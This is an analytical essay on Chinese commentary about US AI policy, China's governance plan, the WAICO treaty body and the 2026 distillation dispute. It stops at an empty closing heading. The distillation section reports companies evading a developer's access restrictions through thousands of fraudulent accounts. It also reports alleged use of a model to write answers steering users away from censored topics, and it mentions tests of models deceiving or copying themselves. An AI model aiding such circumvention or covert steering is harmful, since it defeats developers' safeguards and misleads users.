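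Other Chinese analysts took a similar view that summer. In *Absolute dominance*, Orange Wang reported for the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese strategists wanted Beijing to study the ideas of men such as Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel to understand Washington's wider agenda. Han (2025), who works at CICIR, the Ministry of State Security's think tank, argued in *When Silicon Valley Embraces Politics* that technology companies had moved from lobbying Washington to reshaping it, because computing power, data and social media platforms had become sources of political power in themselves. But he expected the trend to have limits, because most venture capitalists would rather have good returns than political power, and Musk had already fallen out with Trump.

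The idea became harsher with time. In April 2026 Zhang Monan, of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a Beijing think tank, wrote in China-US Focus that a "tech-political complex" was pushing for technological blockades against China. Specialists at three institutions took the tech right seriously, which suggests that interest in the idea went beyond one scholar. Their essays don't show whether any officials shared that interest.

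The tech right's influence explains some sections of the plan much better than others. It fits the instruction to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on AI risk, and the rule that agencies should buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". It does not explain the tariffs or the government finance for exports, which libertarians would normally oppose. Xiao describes the American approach as market-driven in one place and as "state-led industrial policy" in another, and doesn't reconcile the two.

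Much of the plan also had support outside the movement. The Diplomat (2025) pointed out that the plan's support for open models, which anyone can download and modify, responded to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek's and did not fundamentally depart from Biden's approach.

Silicon Valley companies also disagree with one another. In Guancha.cn's interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, says that companies' positions follow their business models. Nvidia wants only the most advanced chips controlled, Anthropic supports strict controls, and Meta prefers an open ecosystem. Start-ups fear safety rules that only large companies could afford. A movement that included all of them could hardly have a single policy on China.

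### Whether the plan targets China and divides the world

Cai is much more direct than Xiao about the plan's purpose. In Cai's account, American technology policy towards China has gone through three stages. The first Trump administration tried to keep American technology from particular companies, above all Huawei. The Biden administration targeted the whole process by which China builds advanced AI, from chip design to high-bandwidth memory. The second Trump administration has kept those restrictions and added a contest for "dominance over the global AI ecosystem". Cai's main evidence is the plan's promise to export the full American "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to allies and partners.

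Cai says all three administrations regarded China as America's most important competitor in AI. In Cai's view, Americans debate how to compete and what to sacrifice for it, but no serious camp is opposed to competing. In China Focus' *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, Sun, a Tsinghua scholar, said some Chinese scholars thought Trump's National Security Strategy had narrowed the rivalry to its economic and technological core and a few geopolitical flashpoints. If they are right, AI would be among the last issues on which Washington eased up.

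The plan partly supports Cai's reading. It usually refers to "adversaries" or "rivals", but it does name China. It calls for the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and it includes a complaint that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for surveillance. But 23 of the plan's 30 sections are in the two domestic pillars, and many of those sections would make sense even if China had no AI industry.

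The plan also did not settle how far to go in withholding technology. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy site, noted that the plan called for denying chips to adversaries a week after the administration had approved the H20 for China, and that it gave little guidance on weighing Nvidia's market share against the benefits of denial. Cai calls this side of Trump's policy "transactionalism". Xiao's essay does not cover this side because it leaves out the controls.

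The plan provides stronger evidence for the charge that Washington is dividing the world into technology blocs. Its goal is to turn America's lead into "an enduring global alliance", and Washington would offer the American stack to every country willing to join. It would ask allies to copy American export controls and not to "backfill" by selling China what American companies may not. Allies that refuse could face secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. "The two camps are now being formed," an analyst told Semafor in *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025). The British institute Chatham House published its criticism as *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025).

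These threats target countries that supply China. The plan has no comparable penalty for countries that buy Chinese models, and instead tries to win them over with export finance and ready-made packages. A Dutch maker of chip tools might therefore have to choose a side, while an Indonesian bank choosing a chatbot would not. Cai argues that China should respond by offering third countries another option, so that they depend less on a single supplier, and warns against replacing dependence on America with dependence on China.

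### The state press

State media were generally harsher than the scholars, but the most official texts were the vaguest about whom they were criticising. *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025), an editorial in China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, appeared five days after the American plan. The editors worried that "certain major players" saw AI as the trigger for "a game of thrones" and insisted that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony, but they did not name the United States or its plan. Global Times (2025), which is usually quick to attack Washington, carried an official readout's approving words about China's proposed AI organisation.

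Individual contributors were sometimes more specific. Xinhua published a column by Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua professor of public policy, with a note that the views were the author's own. In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, Liang (2025) contrasted the Chinese document's language of cooperation with American passages about "free-riding" adversaries and strong export controls, and called the geopolitical undertones "unmistakable". But Liang wrote of "specific countries' influence" where the American heading has "Chinese influence".

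Liang was a vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and CGTN gave Xiao the same title in *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), published in July 2026. The contrast between Liang's column and Xiao's essay is therefore unlikely to come from a difference between rival institutions. The outlet and the occasion probably mattered more, since Liang's job was to promote a Chinese document and Xiao was explaining an American one.

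The fiercest attack came from an American, Harvey Dzodin, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. In *Global cooperation key to regulating AI*, an opinion article for *China Daily*, Dzodin (2025) called the plan "an irresponsible political diatribe against China". He predicted that it would split markets, force countries to choose sides and weaken safety guardrails. The plan's text supports the prediction about markets, but "diatribe" is a poor description of a document that is mostly about permits, power lines and training electricians. Dzodin also implied that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had spoken in Shanghai about AI escaping human control, considered the plan an existential threat, but the article quotes nothing by Hinton about the plan.

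Another *China Daily* column, Zhang Xi's *Use AI for global prosperity, not for dominance* (2025), drew on an article by Zeng Jinghan of the City University of Hong Kong to argue that America's "zero-sum tactics" could fragment international standards. To show that China was better at putting AI to use, Zhang also quoted an American expert's remark that the United States had "totally ignored" applications. By the time the column appeared, the White House had named slow adoption as the main bottleneck and proposed measures to deal with it, which Xiao later described in some detail. The remark may have been a fair comment on earlier policy.

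Some scholars, like the newspapers, did not name the countries they criticized. In an August 2025 essay, Wang Dong, a Peking University professor who later contributed to *Qiushi*, and his colleague Zhang Xueyu blamed only "some countries" for treating AI superiority as a geopolitical tool, as the *China Daily* editors did. Peking University iGCU's *China's Vision in Global AI Governance* (2025) reproduces the essay.

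The newspaper writers and Xiao and Cai differ most over how the rivalry began. The newspaper writers present the race as something America has chosen and could presumably give up. Xiao and Cai see it as a settled American aim that two very different presidents have pursued, so a new president would probably change only the methods. Their account is better supported, since the main chip controls date from 2022. If they are right, Beijing has less reason to expect public appeals for cooperation to change American policy.

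### Whether Washington gave up safety for speed

Dzodin's claim about guardrails is a blunt version of a common Chinese reading. Xiao says more mildly that the administration puts technological progress ahead of "precautionary oversight". Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu warned more generally that countries pursuing breakthroughs may release AI agents before anyone adequately regulates or understands them.

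The plan's text contradicts the blunt version of this reading. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. It proposes a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and on ways to control AI systems and defend them from attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office previously called the AI Safety Institute, would test the most powerful models for national security risks, including whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The plan would also prepare emergency teams for failures of AI systems.

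The biosecurity section goes beyond testing and would require any institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that check both the requested sequence and the customer. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Hopkins's summary of these provisions, points out that the plan calls for enforcement rather than just a signed promise. The legal researchers at LawAI were "particularly excited" about the sections on testing and interpretability. Xiao, Liang and Dzodin mention none of this.

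The milder version is largely correct. CAISI would test models "in partnership with" their developers, and no recommendation obliges a company to submit a model or to hold back one that fails. *America's AI Action Plan* praises Trump for cancelling Biden's executive order on AI, which had emphasised safeguards against harm, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*. It also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders for anything that "unduly" burdens AI. Even interpretability is included partly for the sake of speed, because the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

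The administration thus dropped the idea of regulating AI companies for safety but kept government research and testing, at least on paper. A Chinese critic could reasonably call voluntary tests weak protection, but would have trouble arguing that China's own plan, released the same week, was stricter. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, a comparison of the two, found the American plan more detailed on advanced AI. The American plan names particular dangers and assigns specific agencies to assess them, while the Chinese plan calls in general terms for timely risk assessment and "targeted" responses.

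### Are the two countries' policies converging?

The same comparison challenges the Chinese commentary more broadly, arguing that the two governments have arrived at much the same policy despite their rhetoric. Both want to spread AI through their own economies, support exports and open models, and aim to manage the risks without slowing development.

The United States and China now both put growth ahead of AI safety, but they reached that position differently. Biden's officials had concentrated on the capabilities of the most advanced models, partly because they thought AI might soon begin to improve itself rapidly. Trump's plan focuses more on getting hospitals, farms and factories to use AI. China had spent several years restraining its technology companies, then eased those restrictions to revive the economy. Safety has become a lower priority in the United States and, slowly, a higher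 one in China.

Cai agrees with part of this. American companies are trying to catch up in power supply and industrial applications, Cai told Guancha.cn, while China is strengthening its basic research, chips and advanced models. "America's AI Action Plan" seems to accept the first point, since it says that the country's energy capacity has hardly grown in the past half-century, while China has expanded its grid quickly.

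The main argument against convergence is that the two governments have different aims. Another Just Security article observed that both want more computing infrastructure, but that Beijing presents it as a way to support poorer countries and Washington as a way to power America's own AI. ChinaTalk compared the American plan with China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 and found that the Chinese plan dealt mainly with transforming China's own economy and society, and hardly at all with the balance of power with Washington. ChinaTalk cautioned that this described only what the state chose to publish, and that the army and the foreign ministry were almost certainly thinking about the race.

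The argument for convergence is convincing on methods but weaker on how each government treats other countries. The White House intends to favour countries that join its alliance and adopt its export controls, whereas Beijing publicly offers its technology to all. This difference gives some support to the Chinese complaint about blocs, but much less to the newspapers' picture of one country racing while the other serves humanity, since Beijing also wants market share and influence over standards. If the two governments are now offering similar products, they will increasingly compete for the same buyers. The Just Security article expects Washington to use AI exports to draw in countries that have long balanced between the two powers, such as the Gulf states.

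## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and the claim to responsible leadership

China released its own plan on July 26, 2025, three days after the American one, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual trade fair and diplomatic meeting. *Global AI Governance Action Plan* has 13 points and would fit on four or five pages. The text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) lists the conference as the publisher. No government signed the plan, and it creates no obligations. Apart from the ministry's letterhead, it does not mention China or any other country.

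### What the plan proposes

The Action Plan opens by calling AI "an international public good", meaning that every country should share in its benefits, and most of the 13 points are about how to spread them. This is looser than the economists' definition, in which a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. A model that anyone may download comes fairly close to that definition. Processors and electricity do not, since a data centre's capacity can't serve two customers at once.

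The Global AI Governance Action Plan is most concrete on poorer countries. It calls on "leading countries in AI" to work with developing countries to build infrastructure, set up joint laboratories, run training courses, match suppliers with buyers and assemble datasets. It also lists "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which could matter a good deal commercially. If Indonesia accepted a Chinese laboratory's test results, for example, a Chinese developer could sell a model there without having it tested again.

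China's plan backs the International Telecommunication Union and two other long-established standards bodies, and gives industry a role in speeding up their work. It also calls for a unified system of standards for computing power. Companies whose engineers write much of a standard avoid the cost of redesigning products to meet it, which is one reason America's AI Action Plan raises concerns about Chinese influence over standards.

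The tenth point of the Action Plan covers safety. It calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, controls matched to the level of risk, shared information about threats, emergency responses, and more research on making AI systems interpretable and safe. It also calls for ways to trace AI services to their source to prevent misuse.

The eleventh point contains China's most often repeated position, that countries should "take the U.N. as the main channel" for governing AI. It supports creating two UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. It also ties AI governance to respect for national sovereignty and "developmental differences", which leaves each government free to decide how strictly to regulate.

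Hardly any of this comes with a date, a budget or a responsible agency. The plan does not specify which systems need testing, what result would count as a failure, or who could stop a dangerous model. It does not mention military AI, biological weapons or cyberattacks, though the American plan covers the last two. Its promise of openness covers only the flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, and each government can presumably decide what is sensitive, so Beijing could endorse the whole plan and still restrict its own exports.

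### A reply to Washington, or a plan already in hand

Most of the evidence suggests that officials had prepared the Chinese plan well before the American one was released, although the three-day gap makes it look like a response. The conference takes place every summer, and no host could assemble foreign ministers and UN officials in three days. The 2024 conference had already issued a declaration on much the same themes. The plan's references to the UN come from agreements of September 2024, and the phrase "AI Plus" comes from a Chinese domestic programme. None of the 13 points addresses a specific American proposal.

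The drafters could still have had Washington in mind. Executive Order 14179 gave American officials 180 days to write their plan, so Beijing could expect it around July 22. The Chinese plan's call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" is an implicit complaint about export controls, though China had been making that complaint since 2023.

Premier Li Qiang opened the conference. He warned an audience largely from developing countries about an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. He also called for governments to coordinate their policies and standards, and said that AI should stay under human control however the technology evolved, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*. Speeches are easier to change at the last minute than plans,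 so an official could have sharpened the remark about monopoly after reading the American plan, but the remark would have made sense without it. Most likely, the Chinese plan was independent of the American one and its release benefited from the contrast. State newspapers drew that contrast within days.

### From Li's proposal to a treaty

On the same day, the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai. The action plan does not mention WAICO, perhaps simply because the plan went out in the conference's name, while WAICO was one government's proposal.

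Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that Xi took up the idea himself on November 1, 2025, at the APEC summit of Pacific-rim economies in Gyeongju, South Korea. Trump had already left the country. By the ranking that analysts apply to Chinese statements, this was an important step because it turned a premier's proposal into a commitment by the top leader, which officials could no longer let quietly lapse.

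Still, no country had formally announced that it would join until July 16, 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The next day, Xi opened the conference in person for the first time. He described the organisation as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

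Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The total was 38 by mid-August and still 38 in November.

The founding agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its aim is to promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A Xinhua report from July 19, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) ("World AI Cooperation Organization to focus on three areas of work"), describes its work in more detail. The organization would run training, joint research and policy exchanges; match countries that need AI with countries that supply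 it and encourage open-source projects; and support the UN's role and its development goals.

Safety is among the organisation's aims but is not one of those areas of work. The same report says membership will not place "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" (不必要的约束和限制) on governments' AI development, which makes joining easy. WAICO, as its founders describe it, is therefore much more a development agency and marketplace than a regulator. There is no sign that it could order a laboratory in Beijing or Moscow to stop training a model, though it could teach a ministry in Togo how to test one.

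China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, 2026, in a one-sentence decision published in Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was the first member to ratify. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) ("Foreign ministry: China's early ratification shows sincerity and firm commitment") reports that he also said China would push for the organisation's "substantive operation" (实体化运行) and mentioned a preparatory process. So WAICO was apparently not yet a working organisation sixteen months after Li proposed it, although one August report said it was setting up a secretariat in Shanghai. Reaching this stage in sixteen months is fairly quick for a new treaty body.

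### The American response

In early 2026, before WAICO had any members, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI," according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. He urged countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology. Washington's position had softened slightly by June, when a senior State Department official saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported. At the UN's first AI dialogue, in Geneva in July, American delegates argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese delegates presented their country's cheap open models as a public good.

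The United States had its own groupings. It launched Pax Silica with six allies and partners in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, and by August 2026 the group had 25 signatories. A looser "AI Opportunity Statement" had 35. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Fortune (2026) that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, though Li had proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed.

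On August 14, according to TNW's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling those 35 countries to choose. According to The Jerusalem Post, the draft said that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft did not name China. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both sides' initiatives. The department would not comment on the leak and still had not sent the letter about a week later.

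China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed politicising trade and technology, according to Michael West Media's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race with China*. TNW's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* cited Li Yong, a Chinese trade scholar, who told Global Times that Washington was drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market.

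The American draft letter is useful evidence for Beijing because it calls for exclusivity, whereas Chinese officials had said since July that WAICO's members could work with anyone they liked. But Beijing gives up little by allowing this, since American companies still make the best chips and few governments would join a Chinese organisation that required them to give those up. The letter is also weak evidence of American policy until somebody sends it.

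Washington also had a more conciliatory answer. On September 2, G20 innovation ministers agreed on a statement in favour of pro-innovation policy and worker training. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, presented this as the start of a better offer to the countries that WAICO was courting, although China had also agreed to the statement.

### The UN as main channel

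WAICO is awkward for China's position that the UN should be the main channel for AI rules. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, pointed out that the new body operates outside the UN system. China has therefore spent a year building a separate channel in Shanghai.

Chinese officials would say there is no contradiction. "Main" does not mean "only", WAICO's founding agreement invokes the UN Charter, and supporting the UN is one of the organisation's tasks. They can also cite António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. In the same speech, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", very close to what Li had said about monopoly.

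In August 2025, a month after the Chinese plan came out, the UN established the scientific panel and intergovernmental dialogue that the plan had asked for. Those bodies assess evidence and hold discussions but do not broker sales or train officials, so a separate agency for practical work is defensible.

WAICO also gives China a position it cannot have at the UN, as founder and host of a body that does not include the United States. In the General Assembly, China has one vote among 193 and has to win over sceptical Europeans. Whether WAICO weakens the UN will depend on which proposals China takes to each. If Chinese diplomats start taking proposed standards to Shanghai because they could not get them through Geneva or New York, the critics will have been right. As of November 2026, WAICO had done too little for anyone to tell.

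### The case for China as the responsible party

Together, the plan, the speeches and the new organisation support the argument that China is the responsible power because it offers AI's benefits to everyone and wants to keep the technology safe, while the United States says openly that it wants dominance. Chinese officials seldom spell out this argument in full.

American officials themselves supply the evidence for the first part of the argument, but it supports the conclusion less than the newspapers assume. One country's ambition is not evidence of another's restraint, and two governments can both want to lead. The argument therefore depends on what China offers. "Responsible" here covers both sharing the benefits of AI and controlling its dangers, and a country can easily do a lot of the first and little of the second.

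China has some evidence that it shares its AI. Its companies give away capable models that a university in Ethiopia can download and adapt without asking permission. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026, according to TNW's August article. Download counts are a poor measure of use because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but a gap that wide probably reflects a real difference.

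The 5,000 training places matter less. Over five years, they come to 1,000 a year, or about ten a year for each country if China divided them among 100 countries.

Critics call all this soft power. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that the AI race is leaving behind. Free models also attract users who may later pay for Chinese cloud services, and training courses familiarize officials with Chinese systems. The Chinese reply is that poorer countries had little say before. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, in *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), called WAICO's launch the most notable result of the 2026 conference and credited it with giving the Global South a stronger voice. Most foreign aid serves the donor too, and recipients can still benefit from the training. Whether China is selfless should matter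 less to a recipient government than whether it could switch suppliers later.

Another objection is that China's model of governance centers on governments. Sovereignty is a recurring theme in the plan, and WAICO's members are states. The plan does invite "social organizations, and individual citizens" to take part in developing AI, and its last point is headed "multi-stakeholder". But that point's list of participants for dialogue includes companies, think tanks, international forums, researchers and government departments, and omits groups that campaign for privacy or workers' rights.

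China answers that sovereignty protects weak countries from strong ones, and from foreign companies richer than they are. In a July 2026 position paper, it called on states to respect one another's right to choose their own path in digital technology. This is a serious argument about relations between states, but it does not protect a journalist in Belarus or Iran whose own government is using AI to watch her. Both governments are founding members of WAICO.

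### Safety rules at home

The most damaging objection to China's claim to be a responsible power is that the safety content is thin. Xi was somewhat more specific in July 2026 than the plan had been a year earlier. He urged countries to keep AI under human oversight at all times and to build early-warning and emergency systems in case it escaped control, according to IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules*. In the same speech he told countries not to stretch the concept of national security. The industry ministry issued a plan on AI ethics at the conference, again with tiered risk controls, but none of these documents is binding.

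Chinese officials can reply that they regulate AI at home by law, while Washington relies largely on voluntary cooperation. Much of this is true. Since August 2023, under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing these chatbots, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video. No American federal law imposes similar requirements, though in 2026 California began requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

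But the rules are mostly about what a model says. The 2024 standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model could pass the assessment by declining to discuss Tiananmen Square and still help a competent chemist make a nerve agent. The Interim Measures also exempt models that are not offered to the public, so a laboratory can train a dangerous system and use it internally before the assessment applies. Censors and safety engineers can both describe their work as *ānquán*, which makes the difference between them harder to see.

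China has been slow to pass a broader AI law. The State Council put a comprehensive one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the next plan. In late 2025 the legislature instead added an article to the Cybersecurity Law that refers in general terms to AI ethics, risk monitoring and supervision. On November 3, 2026, the economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could close the gap before public release if they apply to training and internal use. The announcement is only a promise, so its value as evidence depends on what the law requires.

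### What Chinese companies have promised and disclosed

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about what the models can do. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, had gone further that May by joining American and European companies in the Seoul AI summit commitments. Those require a company to define what level of risk would be intolerable and to hold back a model if it cannot keep the risks below that level.

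In 2025, outsiders could see little sign that the promises were being kept. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F in its *AI Safety Index* in July, the same month as the Shanghai plan. The best American company got only a C+. The institute relied heavily on what companies publish, and acknowledged that Chinese companies disclose information differently and face stricter rules at home. The low grades could therefore mean that the companies did little testing or that they published little about it.

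DeepSeek's R1 model suggests that it was partly the second. The company released R1 in January 2025 without detailed safety results. People had been downloading the model for eight months when DeepSeek published those results in September, as the paper on R1 appeared in *Nature*. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate.

The most thorough Chinese testing came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a study that tested whether Chinese and foreign models could help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, deceive or copy themselves. The action plan, released in the same city that month, leaves out these dangers. Chinese researchers were already measuring them, so ignorance cannot explain the omission. The diplomats writing for a hundred governments apparently preferred a text about development, which nearly all of those governments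 wanted and which committed China to less.

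## The distillation dispute of 2026 and the charge of AI hegemony

China points to its free models when it claims to share the benefits of AI. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, and later the White House, said that Chinese developers had improved these models through large-scale, unauthorised distillation. In April, China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless. By July, officials in Washington were talking about sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism".

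### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer writes many questions and tasks and sends them to a strong model, the "teacher". The developer saves the teacher's answers and trains a weaker model, the "student", to produce similar ones. Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers resemble the teacher's. The student never receives the teacher's weights, code or training data.

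The teacher model can also write out its reasoning for the student model to imitate, grade the student's attempts, or generate practice exercises. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues formally introduced distillation in 2015, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), one of the fullest Chinese defences of the accused companies.

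AI companies routinely distill their own models. Large models are expensive to run, so a company trains a smaller one on the large model's answers and sells it for less. It owns both models, so it needs nobody's permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Anthropic post that began the public dispute in February, itself called distillation "widely used and legitimate".

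Anthropic objected to competitors distilling Claude without permission. It does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It argued that distillation gave competitors powerful capabilities at a fraction of the development cost, and that the copies were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop a model from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also said distillation undermined American chip controls. American officials went further and called the practice theft of intellectual property.

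### Who accused whom, and on what evidence

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. In a more detailed account, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them run by commercial resellers.

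MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of those exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for only about 150,000, or roughly 1%. A small set of well-chosen answers can still be useful. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers and to write harmless replacements for questions about dissidents and Party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably meant to use the replacements to teach its models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

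Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, payment methods and request data. It said that some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other AI companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But the post contains no account records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it competes with these companies and has long supported chip controls.

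The US government joined the dispute on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly Chinese entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". A State Department cable told American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. On July 22 Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, released six days earlier. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

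On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that since late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

Washington's claims grew stronger during the year. In the April memo, it conceded that models built through distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported. By September, the agencies were describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to a passage CyberScoop quoted.

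### From "groundless" to "AI hegemonism"

China's replies also became harsher and longer. The two main ones came in April and July, and the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) extended the argument in September.

| | April 24 | July 27 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | MOFCOM spokesperson | MOFCOM spokesperson |
| Trigger | White House memo | Talk of investigations and sanctions | Security agencies' advisory |
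| Charge | "Technological coercion" | "AI hegemonism" | Technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power |
| Legal argument | None | No legal grounds; double standards | The same, plus unfair terms in user agreements |
| Threat | None | "All necessary measures" if China suffers substantive harm | "Countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies |

Answering a reporter at a briefing, Guo called the claims "utterly groundless" and asked Washington to respect facts and do more for scientific cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). He did not discuss what distillation is or whether it is legal. He had little reason to say more, since the memo contained no threat of a specific penalty against a specific company and Trump was due in Beijing within weeks.

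The threat became more concrete on July 21, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the government could impose sanctions if it found foreign models "stealing from US companies", according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026). MOFCOM published a formal response six days later.

The ministry's English version, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, says that the American practices lacked a factual basis and legal grounding, applied double standards, and were "a typical form of AI hegemonism". The ministry answered the charge of copying by saying that Chinese models had come out very soon after the leading American ones and that some were already ahead in certain capabilities. It accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, and cited nearly 200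 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) used the term 人工智能霸权主义 (*réngōng zhìnéng bàquán zhǔyì*) in its original Chinese statement. The ending *zhǔyì* ("-ism") makes it a charge about a policy, whereas *bàquán* alone can also describe a dominant position. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) uses "AI hegemony", which blurs this difference.

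The phrase "AI hegemonism" put an existing idea into new words. On July 22 Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM's trade academy, had told Global Times that Bessent's remarks showed a "technological hegemony mindset". The September statement went back to "technological hegemony" (科技霸权) and did not repeat "AI hegemonism", so officials had apparently not yet made the July phrase standard.

The three replies differ partly because of which ministry was speaking, so they do not simply show a steady hardening of China's position. On September 9, the day MOFCOM threatened countermeasures, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that she had not read the American reports. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026) quotes her asking Washington to avoid unfounded accusations and calling for the two countries to cooperate. Her reply was if anything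 milder than Guo's in April. The diplomats' tone changed little, even as Beijing hardened its response to possible trade penalties.

Both MOFCOM statements also asked for dialogue. The July statement appealed to the consensus between Trump and Xi, and talks on AI opened two months later. Because the threats of retaliation were conditional, the ministry could defend its companies without committing itself to actions that could disrupt those talks.

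### Did the companies do it?

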